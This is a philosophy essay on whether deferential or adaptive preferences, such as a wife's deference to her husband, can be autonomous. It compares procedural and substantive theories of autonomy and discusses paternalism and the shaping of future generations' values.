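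People who taught women to defer have often used fear, ignorance and punishment, so there is good reason to examine how a particular wife became deferential. But the fourth premise needs only one possible exception. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a woman who goes hungry for her husband's benefit in a society with no norm or expectation that wives do this. She does it out of a love with which she fully identifies. Enoch doesn't consider her situation ideal, but he sees no failure of autonomy in it. He thinks that, whatever a preference's content, we can describe circumstances in which someone would hold it autonomously.

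A critic who claims that every such case involves a hidden fault would need independent evidence of that fault, as Christman requires for anything that inhibits reflection.

A better objection is that lessons in deference may differ from lessons in independence in form as well as content. A girl who learns that her opinions matter less than her brother's may stop forming them, while a girl who learns to rely on herself gets practice in thinking. If so, Edith and Ruth could never really match. Many upbringings probably do differ in this way, but the fault would then be the girl's lost confidence or lack of practice, which a proceduralist could look for directly. A wife can think that her husband should have the final say without thinking herself a poor judge, and Edith shows no sign of either fault when she argues with her friends.

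Complete deference might also fail a procedural test because the person gives up something the test requires. Mary Barbara Walsh develops this idea in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (2023). She requires competence, roughly the ability to appraise one's own life and to choose independently of outside pressure and mental illness. She also borrows Westlund's requirement that the person be ready to engage with other points of view. To these she adds that both should be checked at many moments, from when the person acquired the value into her future. For example, a woman may have been coerced into an arranged marriage and later chosen to continue it, well aware of the alternatives. Walsh can say that the woman was coerced at first and that her choice later became autonomous.

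Checking a person's future matters most in cases of obedience. Walsh imagines Sister Mary, a nun who took vows of poverty, chastity and obedience as a young adult. She can obey autonomously for the rest of her life, as long as she stays aware that she could do otherwise and keeps choosing to obey. A deferential wife can do the same, even if she thinks refusing would be wicked. But Walsh, like Mill, excludes slavery, because a person who sells himself gives up choices that belong to his future self.

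Here a procedural test seems to reject a choice because of what the person chose. But Walsh counts a choice as autonomous at a given moment if the person shows enough competence and reflection then, and someone could meet that standard while selling himself. She can show only that his later submission stops being autonomous once he can no longer choose otherwise. People also limit their future selves when they have children or give away a kidney, and few would conclude that those choices weren't theirs. To treat the sale differently, Walsh needs the plausible value premise that the capacity for future choice matters more than the other things people irrevocably give up.

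The fourth premise therefore needs one qualification. If a wife lets her husband decide even whether she should go on deferring, no woman who values independence can match her, because a woman like Ruth decides that for herself. Westlund's test excludes this kind of deference too. Edith's deference is less extreme, so the premise still holds for her.

### Neutrality about content, reflection and distortion

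In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen distinguishes a test's neutrality about outcomes from its neutrality about reasons. A theory restricts outcomes if, for example, it rules out any autonomous choice of slavery. It restricts reasons if it rules out autonomously choosing suicide to escape physical pain but allows it for other reasons. Stoljar's account of the contraceptive risk-takers restricts reasons, because she objects to the norm a woman acts on and not to the risk itself.

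Freyenhagen argues that nobody can define autonomy without normative content, though some writers seem to want such a definition. Even choosing a voting system means choosing between norms, since proportional representation makes parliament reflect the vote more closely, while first-past-the-post tends to produce a decisive result. Similarly, a procedural test of autonomy includes views about the worth of reflection and about what distorts it.

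Freyenhagen points out that a test requiring everyone to weigh all the relevant information before every decision would impose an examined life on people who may not want one. Some religious communities, for example, value passivity in decisions as a way of being open to God. Christman avoids the worst of this problem because he asks only how a person would react if she reflected. But that imagined reaction still determines which values are hers, and someone who believes her values are hers because God gave them to her could reject this. Westlund and Walsh are less neutral about reflection, since they require people to actually be ready to answer for themselves or to consider other lives.

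Distortion raises similar problems. Christman counts manifestly inconsistent beliefs as a defect, but Freyenhagen thinks reasonable people can disagree about that. Someone who ought to care for his sick mother and also ought to join the resistance faces a real dilemma, and recognising it is not faulty thinking. Manipulation is even harder to define neutrally, because it is difficult to distinguish from ordinary persuasion without some view of how people ought to treat one another. Enoch adds that a list of distorting influences would not be enough, because we would also want to know why those influences undermine autonomy when others don't.

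A proceduralist may reply that these norms concern good thinking, not good living. Freyenhagen answers that people also disagree about what counts as evidence and about where ethics begins. This shows that the norms are contestable, but a norm such as a rule against inconsistent beliefs doesn't favour either woman in the matched pair, Edith or Ruth. A theorist can therefore give up neutrality about reflection, and some neutrality about distortion, and still be unable to exclude Edith.

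In Walsh's example of oppressive socialisation, a student chooses nursing after thinking it over. When she was a girl, people praised her for looking after a sick sibling, her school counsellor steered her towards nursing, and she saw that most nurses were women. Walsh says that such influences may have made the choice less autonomous in its origins. But suppose that people praised a boy for repairing radios, his counsellor steered him towards engineering, and he saw that most engineers were men. A test that considers only competence and openness to alternatives must treat him in the same way. Walsh could accept this, since she thinks autonomy comes in degrees. The test would then detect one-sided encouragement, and she would need a further premise about disadvantage to say that only the girl's encouragement was oppressive. She also concedes that her approach depends partly on how people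 assess their own histories, and that oppression may have tainted those assessments.

Some theorists would instead ask whether a person had good reasons for changing her preferences. According to Enoch, Henry Richardson's 2001 paper on autonomy's normative presuppositions treated the benefits of adapting one's preferences as ordinary reasons to adapt them. Enoch disagrees. He describes a teenager who longs to compose great music, finds that she lacks the talent, and persuades herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could compose. Giving up the longing may make her happier, but this doesn't show that philosophy is the better career, just as a bribe to believe something isn't evidence that it is true. If autonomy required people to change their preferences for good reasons, theorists would have to settle this dispute first. Enoch thinks that responding to the wrong kind of reason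 can make a preference somewhat irrational without making it any less the person's own.

The remaining accounts give up neutrality in other ways. Hill's diagnosis of servility restricts the reasons for which a wife can autonomously defer to her husband. Benson requires a person to regard herself as fit to answer for her conduct, though he restricts neither outcomes nor reasons. Oshana leaves people free to want anything but limits how much control one person may have over another's life.

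### Accepting that Edith is autonomous

Dworkin and Christman accept the argument's conclusion. Dworkin wrote that an autonomous person "can be a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner", and Christman denies that his theory is defective if autonomous people want demeaning or even evil things.

Enoch finds it hard to believe that a woman in a patriarchal society chooses autonomously when she starves herself so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She approves of her choice at every level, without inner conflict, and Enoch takes this harmony as a sign that she is less autonomous. A follower of Frankfurt could reply that if no part of her objects, she has no other self for the choice to betray. Enoch calls that picture depressing, because it would mean that oppression had succeeded completely, and he would accept it only if there were no alternative.

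Enoch also claims that Christman must call the woman fully autonomous once her oppression goes deep enough. This overlooks Christman's requirement that nothing distort her reflection, since deep oppression often works by keeping people from considering alternatives. His objection to Christman is strongest when the woman can think about food and family as clearly as anyone else. Someone who calls her autonomous can still say that hunger is bad for her and that the custom is unjust, but can no longer claim that her preference belongs to the custom rather than to her.

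Knutzen's *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (2020) raises a different problem for this response. He contrasts formal accounts, which define autonomy by structure or procedure, with accounts that require a capacity to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. He thinks defenders of formal accounts must explain why information about facts matters so much more to autonomy than information about values. On Christman's test, his imagined revolutionary may lose her claim to autonomy because she doesn't know that kidnappers instilled her devotion to the cause, while a wife who doesn't know that she is her husband's equal can keep hers. Christman would repeat that we shouldn't have to settle moral disputes before saying who acts freely. That is a good reason for a government to prefer his test, but it doesn't show that ignorance stops the revolutionary, and not the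 wife, from governing herself.

*Autonomy and Orthonomy* takes a position like Knutzen's. It discusses Philip Pettit and Michael Smith's proposal to replace the ideal of self-rule with right rule, which they call orthonomy. It argues instead for keeping autonomy but including in it the rational capabilities that help people govern themselves. This account still wouldn't exclude Edith if, like Wolf's condition, it required only a capacity.

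### Values that reasonable people could share

Freyenhagen proposes that liberals ask whether reasonable people could accept the values in a theory, rather than whether the theory is neutral. By reasonable people he means those willing to let arguments change their minds, who may still disagree after long and free discussion. He wants to determine the threshold at which an adult receives the full set of liberal rights, and he sets aside autonomy as an ideal of character.

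Freyenhagen supports the proposal with examples from law. Germany's Basic Law voids any agreement that restricts the right to form a union, so a worker can't bind herself to stay out of one. Legislators and regulators in Britain have capped the interest on some loans and required lenders to check that customers can afford them. He interprets such rules using John Rawls's idea of citizens as free and equal people who can revise their view of a good life. Crushing debt threatens that status, so on this interpretation autonomy itself rules out certain contracts, as it rules out selling oneself into slavery. People with very different outlooks nevertheless support the rules.

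The examples show that shared values can limit what people may do with their rights, but they are weaker evidence about autonomy. A court that refuses to enforce a ruinous loan may be protecting the borrower from harm, or the lender's competitors from unfair practices, without denying that the borrower signed autonomously. Freyenhagen admits that actual laws often leave their justification open in this way.

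Freyenhagen's proposal treats slavery and deference differently. Almost everyone in a modern democracy could agree that nobody can bind himself to be a slave. But many religious citizens who are open to argument believe that a wife should defer to her husband, so there is no such agreement that she can't do so autonomously. To exclude Edith on these terms, liberals would have to show that those citizens would change their minds after enough free discussion.

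He also acknowledges that judgments about what reasonable people could accept are fallible. Past societies agreed on views about slavery and women that we now think no reasonable person could hold. In such a society, people applying his criterion in good faith might have decided that the rebellious wife was the one who lacked autonomy. Agreement can justify including a value in a legal test without showing that the value is part of self-government.

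### Asking whether injustice shaped the value

Enoch's own solution is to judge the history of a preference morally. He distinguishes having the last word about one's life from living by one's own commitments, and his concern here is the second. On his account, a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The fox who stops wanting grapes because they are too high may be irrational, but his preference does not count as non-autonomous on this test. If he had a right to grapes within his reach and someone moved them, his new indifference would be non-autonomous.

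The same idea explains why Enoch judges the two hungry wives differently. Unjust norms shaped the preference of the wife in the patriarchal society, while the other wife acts from love alone. He prefers this explanation to one based on what the wives prefer, partly because people can also use unjust means to give someone better values. If reformers brainwashed a bigot into kindness, his kindness would be admirable but not fully his own.

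An injustice can affect what someone wants without undermining his autonomy. Enoch imagines a man whose kidnappers hold him for years in a room that happens to contain a piano. He learns to love playing and continues after his release. The kidnapping helped cause this preference, but the fact that it was unjust was incidental. Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a preference is less autonomous when the injustice was worse or did more to shape it.

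This test gives a clearer verdict on slaves than Christman's does. Enslavement wronged both the slave whom a tyrant conditioned and the slave who schooled himself to be content, and it shaped what each wants, whereas nobody wronged the monk who came to love his single room. The test can also distinguish Edith from Ruth, if it wrongs a girl to teach her that wives should defer but doesn't wrong her to teach her to be independent.

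Enoch warns that the account would be circular if the injustice were the same loss of autonomy that the test is supposed to explain. Clara's parents clearly wronged her in other ways, since they denied her an education, but Edith's parents gave her a good one. To say that Edith's parents wronged her, Enoch needs a separate complaint, such as that it demeans a girl to teach her that women should take second place. Her parents would deny this. They might be mistaken, but we can't apply the test to Edith without deciding that they are.

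Another difficulty concerns people who value independence because of an injustice. Suppose a woman leaves a husband who treated her like a servant, and afterwards values her independence above everything else. Unlike the pianist, she has her preference because she saw that someone had wronged her. Read literally, Enoch's condition counts against her as much as against a wife who learned to submit. He could say that the injustice didn't shape her preference in the appropriate way, but he offers no general account of which ways are appropriate. He could also say that she has made the preference her own. Enoch allows for this when a person understands how an injustice shaped her preference and then endorses it, as long as the motives behind the endorsement don't have the same fault. This seems right about her, but Edith may have done the same. The verdict on Edith would then depend on the quality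 of her reflection, as it did for Christman.

The matched-process argument therefore still applies. If two women's values formed through processes with the same formal features, and nobody wronged either woman, the one who values deference passes the test just as the one who values independence does. Enoch welcomes this result. He gives up neutrality about which influences distort a person's values, but remains neutral about the values themselves.

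Enoch's condition may also miss some similar cases. *Consent and the formation of preferences* (2026), a post on the Blog of the APA, describes a patient who agrees to risky surgery. Films, schools and parents have taught the patient that only productive lives are valuable, and the illness will end the one kind of work that seems to count. The post suggests that we might doubt whether this consent is fully effective. Yet it is hard to say whose injustice towards the patient produced it. Enoch can allow for other faults, because he does not present injustice as the only source of non-autonomy. He also thinks that we can usually rely on obvious injustices without a complete theory of justice. If a demanding theory implied that many of our preferences are not fully autonomous, he would regard that as a sad fact about politics.

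### Dividing the question

Mackenzie thinks theorists keep producing counterexamples to each other's accounts because they treat autonomy as a single thing with one set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper, she therefore separates self-determination (external opportunity), self-governance (skill), and self-authorization (a sense of one's own authority). Self-authorization also depends on whether others recognise the person as entitled to decide.

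Mackenzie shares Oshana's view that people under another's control lack something important, but she thinks Oshana goes too far in denying that they can govern themselves. Some people under severe oppression still set goals and have commitments that are clearly their own. Mackenzie also recognises a level between local and global autonomy, which covers a whole area of life, so a woman can be highly independent in her work while someone dominates her at home.

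The division shows where a value premise is needed. Mackenzie holds that social conditions restricting self-determination are unjust, and she gives opportunities priority over mere freedom from interference, so she has to decide which opportunities matter. A theorist who agreed with her about this could still use a content-neutral test of self-governance. If the law or the job market treats wives badly, Edith might pass that test completely and still have too few opportunities. We could then criticise her circumstances without claiming that her values are not her own.

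But this doesn't capture Stoljar's feminist intuition, which is about the preference itself. If Edith has good opportunities, sound judgment and a sense of her own authority, Mackenzie's dimensions give no reason to call her deference non-autonomous unless we add a restriction on content back into one of them.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the main tests to four people. The slave is the one who taught himself to be content and can explain why. Edith and Clara live under laws that treat spouses equally. The nun, Sister Mary, is assumed to have had other good options when she took her vows and to be free to leave the convent. Khader's row concerns wellbeing because her test identifies adaptive preferences, not failures of autonomy.

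| Test | Contented slave | Edith (reflection intact) | Clara (reflection stunted) | Nun who chose obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christman, 2009 | Unsettled: would seeing slavery's part in his contentment alienate him from it? | Passes: she knows her history and keeps the value | Unsettled: how much of her critical capacity survived, and how would she react without the distortion? | Passes: she doesn't repudiate her vocation |
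| Walsh | Fails: he can't later withdraw his submission | Passes: she has considered other lives and still can | Fails at first: she knew of no alternative; she may pass later | Passes while she goes on choosing to obey |
| Westlund | Passes: he answers critics for himself | Passes: she argues with friends who disagree | Unsettled: how would she answer questions nobody has asked her? | Passes if she doesn't refer every challenge to her superiors |
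| Stoljar, 2000 | Depends on whether he accepts a false norm about his worth | Fails if a false norm is enough; may pass if she could recognise it as false | Fails: she can't see that the norm is false | Depends on whether she obeys because she thinks women count for less |
| Oshana | Fails: his master controls his life | Depends on whether she has the power, money and support to live otherwise | Depends on the same facts, and on whether she set her own values | Fails while her superiors direct her life |
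| Enoch | Fails: enslavement wronged him and shaped his wants | Falls short if her upbringing wronged her and she hasn't made the value her own | Fails: her parents wronged her | Passes if no injustice shaped her choice |
| Khader | Adaptive: slavery prevents flourishing, and most people would come to value freedom | Probably not adaptive: her circumstances were good | Probably adaptive: her circumstances were poor, and she might change her mind in better ones | Not adaptive if her life meets her basic needs |

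Clara does not clearly pass any test in the table. Edith has trouble only with the tests of Stoljar, Oshana and Enoch, which consider, respectively, the truth of a norm, her actual power and the justice of her upbringing. The nun's case shows whether a theory treats obedience itself as incompatible with autonomy. Only Oshana clearly denies that the nun is autonomous, and she also denies the autonomy of a man who freely chose slavery.

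## Does a verdict of non-autonomy justify overriding someone's values?

Suppose a theorist applies one of these tests and concludes that Clara's deference isn't her own. Other people could respond in several ways. A friend might tell her that she is wrong about what wives owe their husbands. A college might offer her the schooling she missed, and legislators might give her a share of the family's property so she could afford to leave. A women's charity might refuse to pay for her to attend lectures on wifely obedience. A court might even order her to live apart from her husband until she had learned to think for herself.

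Only the court order seems to depend on the verdict of non-autonomy. The friend could argue just as hard with Edith, since a value can be wholly someone's own and still be mistaken. Clara deserves an education because her parents took hers away, and wives need property rights whether or not they defer to their husbands. The charity can decline to promote obedience to anyone. The court, however, would be forcing an adult to live differently for her own good, and the usual objection to that is that she has chosen her life. If the choice isn't really hers, the court seems to have one less reason to leave her alone.

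Philosophers call interference with people for their own good paternalism. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, is mainly concerned with hard paternalism, which imposes severe disadvantages on people for their choices. The disadvantage can be a refusal of help as well as a fine or prison. In her essay on what feminists should want from autonomy, Khader warns against denying small loans to girls who have left school. If someone badly needs help, refusing it can put as much pressure on her as a penalty does.

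### Judging a concept by what it is for

Khader criticizes any account that, like Oshana's, makes good social conditions part of autonomy itself. Defenders of such accounts mostly appeal to intuitions about cases, but Khader thinks this can't settle the matter because feminists' intuitions conflict. Some regard a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement as a model of autonomy, while Oshana regards such a person as a central example of someone who has lost it. Khader therefore asks what feminists need the concept for, and discusses two uses. The first is as an ideal of character, a trait worth cultivating because autonomous people are more likely to question their oppression and to notice when others are trying to dominate them. The second is to limit paternalism, since autonomy gives others a reason to leave people's decisions alone. She argues that a conception of autonomy should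 serve these purposes in the unjust world we have.

One could object that the effects of using a concept don't show whether it describes people correctly. Khader answers that "autonomy" is partly a philosophers' term of art, so we have some choice among reasonable conceptions of it. This is a good reason not to use Oshana's account to decide whom officials may override. It doesn't show that Taliban Woman controls her own life, and Khader doesn't claim that she does. Khader would say that Taliban Woman lacks opportunities.

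### What should Lydia do?

To test autonomy as an ideal of character, Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour. Her colleagues expect her to straighten her hair, wear expensive clothes, keep a certain figure and always be agreeable. If she complies, they are more likely to see her as competent and give her good cases, but she helps sustain these expectations. If she refuses, she will probably damage her career without changing the norm, since norms usually change only when many people act together. Khader calls such choices tragic because Lydia must either subordinate herself to do well or harm herself to oppose oppression.

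What Lydia should do under an ideal of autonomy depends on which opportunities the ideal includes. If autonomy means taking the opportunities that lead to success in her own society, she should straighten her hair, and feminists would have to count her compliance as a virtue. If it means living as people could live among equals, she should behave as though her colleagues already treated her as an equal, and accept the penalties. Other women could suffer much more for doing the same. Khader mentions someone who reports sexual harassment as though nobody would retaliate, and loses her job. If an account instead required only that good options exist, it would describe what Lydia's society should be like but not what she should do.

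Oshana could accept that last result. A doctor can say that health requires clean water without telling people to drink from a polluted river as though it were clean. Similarly, an account of what people need to control their lives can be meant for employers and legislators. Khader would reply that we already have the concept of opportunity and gain little by calling opportunities autonomy. That may be right, but it is a milder complaint than the charge that the account gives oppressed people harmful advice. That charge applies only if someone recommends the account as an ideal for individuals to live up to.

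### How the verdict can weaken protection

Khader's argument about paternalism is stronger. If freedom from oppression is part of autonomy, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than those who dominate them. If autonomy also gives people authority over their own lives, a husband who dominates his wife has a stronger claim to run his life than she has to run hers.

Such accounts also weaken the usual argument against coercion, that it violates autonomy, and can even make coercion look like a way of providing autonomy. Stoljar had answered Khader's earlier criticisms by saying that women need the freedom to flout oppressive norms, but that nobody needs to force them to. Khader responds that coercion may be the only way for a government to create that freedom, because anyone who breaks a norm alone will suffer for it. She cites Clare Chambers's argument that banning breast implants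 may be the best way to free women from the expectation that they have large breasts.

Supporters of the ban on implants could defend it without judging anyone's autonomy, by arguing that each operation adds to the pressure on other women. Like one common argument for compulsory vaccination, this appeals to harm to others. But if having options is part of being autonomous, the government can also tell a woman who wants implants that it has made her more autonomous by forbidding them. Humphries replies that accounts like Oshana's oppose paternalists' power. This reply works better against officials who want lasting control over someone's life than against a single law that closes one option and opens several.

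Khader also worries about losses that these theories can hide. Lydia may come to enjoy her beauty routines and take pride in being easy to work with. If reformers abolish the practices, she loses something she cares about. She may also no longer know how to be both good and successful, which she used to manage by not making a fuss. A theory that treats opportunities and self-government as parts of one good lets reformers say that her new options make up for the loss. Khader wants reformers to notice such losses, partly because people's objections often reveal practical drawbacks that outsiders have missed, but she doesn't think the losses should stop reform.

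Mackenzie divides autonomy into three separate dimensions to prevent this kind of accounting. Khader replies that someone still has to decide how much each dimension counts. If self-governance always comes first, it looks like the core of autonomy, and the other dimensions seem to be something other than autonomy. Mackenzie could answer that governments owe people opportunities but aren't entitled to impose them. That seems correct, but it relies on a principle about what governments may do, which the three dimensions don't supply.

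Christman rejects social conditions on autonomy when they build in values. Holroyd (2009) had already gone further in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, arguing that if an account requires a person to stand in any particular social relations, value-laden or not, it can't identify who should be safe from hard paternalism. A woman might lose the required relations overnight, through a bereavement or a change in the law, while her judgment remained as good as before. Officials would then have no better claim to decide for her. Oshana objects to giving autonomy this protective role, but Holroyd defends it. In *On the relational conditions for autonomy*, Holroyd (2008) counts limiting paternalism and grounding respect among the reasons we value the concept.

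### Narayan's minimal standard

In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) proposes a minimal standard of autonomy as a limit on state coercion. Under this standard, an adult's choice is autonomous unless she has a serious cognitive or emotional impairment or was literally coerced. Her choice can be autonomous even if she made it under heavy social pressure or had no other morally palatable option.

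Narayan supports this standard with what the Sufi Pirzadi women of India say about seclusion and the burqa. They are neither the "prisoner of patriarchy", who veils only because others force her to, nor the "dupe of patriarchy", who veils because she accepts everything her culture tells her. Narayan thinks Western readers tend to imagine such women as one or the other. The Pirzadi women complain that the burqa makes them faint in hot weather and that they trip into drains because they can't see properly. They joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes, and they call themselves "frogs in a well" because seclusion has kept them ignorant of much that goes on around them.

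Yet the women also have reasons to veil. Many regard the burqa as part of who they are and would feel exposed without it. It lets them go out in a hurry without changing their clothes, or slip off to the cinema while their husbands think they are at the bazaar. They also want the approval of their family elders. Khader, drawing on Narayan's example, adds that the women depend partly on income from a shrine, which would attract fewer people if the women no longer looked pure. Closing the shrine to liberate them would also make them poorer.

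Narayan says such women choose a "bundle of elements", some of which they would drop if they could. Most people accept such bundles, as when someone takes a job she likes in a city she dislikes. Narayan thinks governments should help women drop the elements they don't want by giving them access to education and employment and protecting them from relatives who force them to comply. But she opposes laws that compel women to unveil, because the police would have to enforce them. She asks readers to imagine police in their own country chasing women who wear make-up and threatening to arrest them.

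The interviews are good evidence that these women see the costs of what they do. They don't show that the women's values would pass every test of autonomy, since a woman can weigh costs and benefits shrewdly by standards she has never questioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that minimal accounts overlook the complex ways gender norms affect people's capacity to govern themselves. But it grants that such accounts may be suitable for deciding when the state may interfere, which is how Narayan wants to use hers. She and Stoljar could therefore both be right, if Stoljar is describing whose values a woman acts on and Narayan is describing when officials must leave her alone.

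Even this standard requires care. An official might stretch "emotional impairment" to cover a woman like the physician's wife in Benson's example, who has wrongly come to believe she is mad. And a woman who stays at home because her husband threatens her fails the standard, but that is a reason to use force against him, not her.

### Governing oneself and having the authority to do so

Narayan protects people by making it easy to count as autonomous. Another way to protect them is to accept that someone is not autonomous but deny that this permits anyone to interfere. Daventry (2020), in *Respecting the Oppressed in the Personal Autonomy Debate*, takes this approach to defend substantive theories such as Stoljar's. She distinguishes having the authority to govern oneself from actually doing so, and thinks it plausible that having the authority requires less. Killmister argues that the capacity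 for autonomy is enough for political equality, whether or not a person exercises it. We already think this way about voting. A woman who always votes as her husband tells her may not be governing herself at the polls, but she still has the right to vote.

On this view, the court in Clara's case would have to show not only that her deference isn't her own, but also that she lacks the authority to decide for herself, that it knows what would be better for her, and that its order would achieve this without unacceptable harm when gentler means would not. The cases of the Pirzadi women and Lydia show how easily outsiders can misjudge what people would lose through a change. Narayan would demand a further argument, because she thinks people have a claim to liberty as well as autonomy. A state that forces women to unveil takes away some of their liberty for the sake of autonomy they may never gain.

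Khader suspects that theorists distinguish two kinds of autonomy merely to escape the objection about paternalism, and asks what the more demanding kind explains. The question is a fair one for Oshana, since words like "power" and "opportunity" might describe most of what she means by autonomy. It is less of a problem for a theory about how values form, because a shortage of opportunities doesn't fully describe what happened to Clara, whose parents left her unable to question what they taught her.

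Content-neutral theories don't automatically avoid the danger either. Daventry points out that Christman wants autonomy to limit paternalism, so someone who fails his test loses that protection. If Clara's upbringing destroyed her capacity for critical reflection, she would fail Christman's test and be open to interference. Stoljar also denies that Clara's preference is autonomous, but she thinks the case for coercion should depend on harm. Clara's protection therefore depends less on whether a theory restricts the content of her values than on whether the theorist makes her right to decide conditional on a verdict of autonomy.

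Many people find the verdict insulting even when no one uses it to justify interference. According to Daventry, these critics usually have in mind a woman who is confident, reflective and oppressed. But to use the insult as evidence against a theory of autonomy, they have to know that she deserves to be called autonomous before they know what autonomy is. We don't assume that saying people acted wrongly disrespects them, even if they disagree. And when Stoljar says that Luker's contraceptive risk-takers did not choose autonomously, she blames the society that taught them their norms. Daventry thinks it would be patronising to tell an oppressed woman that she is fully self-governing.

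Diana Meyers raises a different objection, similar to Khader's about Lydia. She thinks demanding theories leave vulnerable women to do most of the work of fighting injustice, since women must find ways around that injustice to count as autonomous. Daventry replies that people who cause oppression or benefit from it may have at least as strong a duty to restore the autonomy it takes away. A demanding theory doesn't require Lydia to restore her autonomy by herself.

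This answers the charge that the verdict is disrespectful in itself, but Friedman's worry is about how people will use it. She predicts that a demanding account will lead people to regard more of their neighbours as unworthy of respect. Daventry can reply that this conclusion is wrong, but people may still draw it. Khader quotes a 2018 collection on autonomy, whose editors report that some people infer from relational theories that certain women's choices need not be respected. She also notes Oshana's claim that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to protect a competent person's autonomy from her own conduct. These are only a few remarks, but they show that theorists as well as officials are tempted to make this inference.

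### Education about genital cutting

Offering someone education is less risky than coercing her, but a teacher can still treat pupils as people whose conclusions need correcting. Meyers (2000), in *Feminism and Women's Autonomy*, looks for educational programmes that avoid this. She considers many forms of genital cutting, from initiation rites in parts of Africa and Asia to "corrective" surgery for ambiguous genitalia in the West. Women exercise agency whether they comply with the practice or resist it, and she denies that those who resist are necessarily more autonomous. She concludes that neither value-neutral nor restrictive theories of autonomy adequately explain these women's position.

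The programmes that Meyers analyses made women more autonomous by strengthening their introspection, empathy and imagination. A woman might, for instance, notice a doubt she had always put aside, think about what genital cutting means to her mother and daughter, or picture a respectable marriage without it. Meyers thinks it matters that the programmes don't alienate women from their culture, because alienation can disable the skills they need. She calls the result "autonomy-within-culture", and says it implies neither endorsing cutting nor being resigned to its continuing.

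The organisers of such a programme may well hope that the practice will die out. They can hope for this without dictating anyone's answer, provided that a woman who still disagrees at the end is not treated as having failed. They also do not need to decide beforehand which women lack autonomy, because Clara could gain a lot from imagining other ways of living, while Edith, who has already done so, would lose little by attending.

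Narayan's standard covers normal adults, so it doesn't protect a mother's decision to have her young daughter undergo genital cutting. The state can stop the mother to protect the child, even if the mother's belief in the practice is completely her own. Hopgood, in *Modernity at the Cutting Edge*, observes that genital cutting seems at first sight a paradigm of justified hard paternalism, but he is describing what adults do to girls who have not reached puberty.

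### Who pays for mistakes?

Every standard will misclassify some people. The table shows what could go wrong if officials used each one to decide whose choices they may override. It includes standards that were never meant for this use.

| Standard | Mistake it risks | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Narayan's minimal standard | Leaving someone alone who never had the means to question a harmful value | Women like Clara, and daughters they bring up the same way |
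| Christman's 2009 test | Guessing wrongly how someone would react to her own history | People whose way of life officials find hard to understand |
| Stoljar's 2000 account | Mistaking a bargain with an oppressive norm for belief in it | Women like the Pirzadi, who know what they are giving up |
| Oshana's conditions | Treating a lack of power as a lack of judgment | Poor and subordinate people in general |

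The officials seldom suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Khader explains what is at stake for the girl who leaves school to marry. If officials keep her in school, she may have to stay in a violent classroom or lose the one marriage that would have taken her out of extreme poverty. She also suffers if they let her leave when she has simply never imagined anything else.

Wrongly leaving someone alone is still easier to correct than wrongly overriding her. A government that wrongly leaves Clara alone can keep offering her schooling, money of her own and a safe place to stay, none of which requires a verdict on her values. A government that wrongly overrides the Pirzadi women is less likely to discover its mistake. The women are best able to report the damage, but officials who have decided that the women's values weren't formed autonomously have a ready reason to dismiss their complaints.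 Whoever wants to override an adult should therefore bear the burden of proof, and that burden should be heavier the more she would lose from the intervention and the harder it would be for her to refuse it.

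## What would each test say about the values of later generations?

People shape the values of later generations through what they teach, build and use up, often without meaning to. Unlike someone who overrides Clara or the Pirzadi women, they don't have to overrule an adult who already wants something, because the people they influence can't yet object. Those people may grow up to be as content with subordination as Hill's deferential wife, and we can ask whether their values are their own, just as we can ask about hers.

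### How successors differ from contemporaries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes several ways our relations with people who will live after we are dead differ from those with our contemporaries. Present people can affect the desires and circumstances of remote successors, who can't affect the course of present people's lives at all. This imbalance is permanent, whereas power shifts among contemporaries. Present choices also determine who will exist. The European Commission found that more than a million babies may have resulted from its student exchange programme, Erasmus, and most of them would probably never have existed without it. Present people also can't identify any of their remote successors individually.

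The encyclopedia draws these contrasts to discuss justice, so their consequences for tests of autonomy are inferences. A successor who learned deference along with her first words has, like Clara, no earlier self who could have resisted it. We can compare Clara with contemporaries who live differently, but if a whole generation inherits one outlook, there may be nobody to compare her successor with. Christman's 1991 test then depends almost entirely on whether anything inhibited the successor's reflection.

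Present people also help to cause the values they are judging, whereas Christman had no part in training the woman he imagined, who wanted only domestic service. We are more like parents to later generations. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which parents violate if they close off important choices before the child is old enough to make them.

Zwarthoed, in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, says people can impose a way of life on others either by instilling its values in them or by leaving them only the means to live that way. She points out that a generation can use only the second method on people whose lives never overlap with its own, and that even then those people may find new uses for what they inherit, such as turning churches into libraries. But most generations overlap with the next,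 so a value can reach distant generations through a long series of parents and teachers.

We also can't question people who don't exist yet. Christman's, Stoljar's and Westlund's tests all depend on how a particular person thinks. Sperry complained that Stoljar judged real women from generalisations, but anyone judging the unborn has only generalisations to use. Khader's aid worker can't deliberate with future people about what flourishing requires. Present people have more influence over whether their successors will inherit open schools, property rights and hospitals than over how those successors will think. Oshana's and Nussbaum's tests are therefore easier to use in planning for successors, though this doesn't make either a better account of whose values the successors will have.

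### Plastic trees and electronic birds

The best-known discussion of shaping future people's preferences is about nature. In 1973 Martin Krieger asked in *Science* what was wrong with plastic trees, and guessed that there was "very little wrong with them". He argued that people's experience of nature depends on their society, so artificial trees could give most people the feeling of nature. Brian Barry later imagined people strolling contentedly on astroturf while electronic birds sang overhead. In a passage that Zwarthoed quotes, he said we can't help believing that "something horrible would have happened to human beings" who didn't miss real nature.

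If we measure what successors are owed by whether they get what they want, Barry's imagined people have no complaint. Barry considered using our own idea of a good life as the measure instead, but thought it presumptuous and unfair to make successors' choices for them. He preferred to leave them the opportunity to live what they consider a good life.

This requires a way to compare opportunities. Zwarthoed explains that we can't just count options because, as Amartya Sen pointed out, a choice among a bad, a terrible and a disastrous option would then be as valuable as a choice among three excellent ones. We also can't value a set of options by the one our successors would prefer, because they may learn to prefer whatever we leave them.

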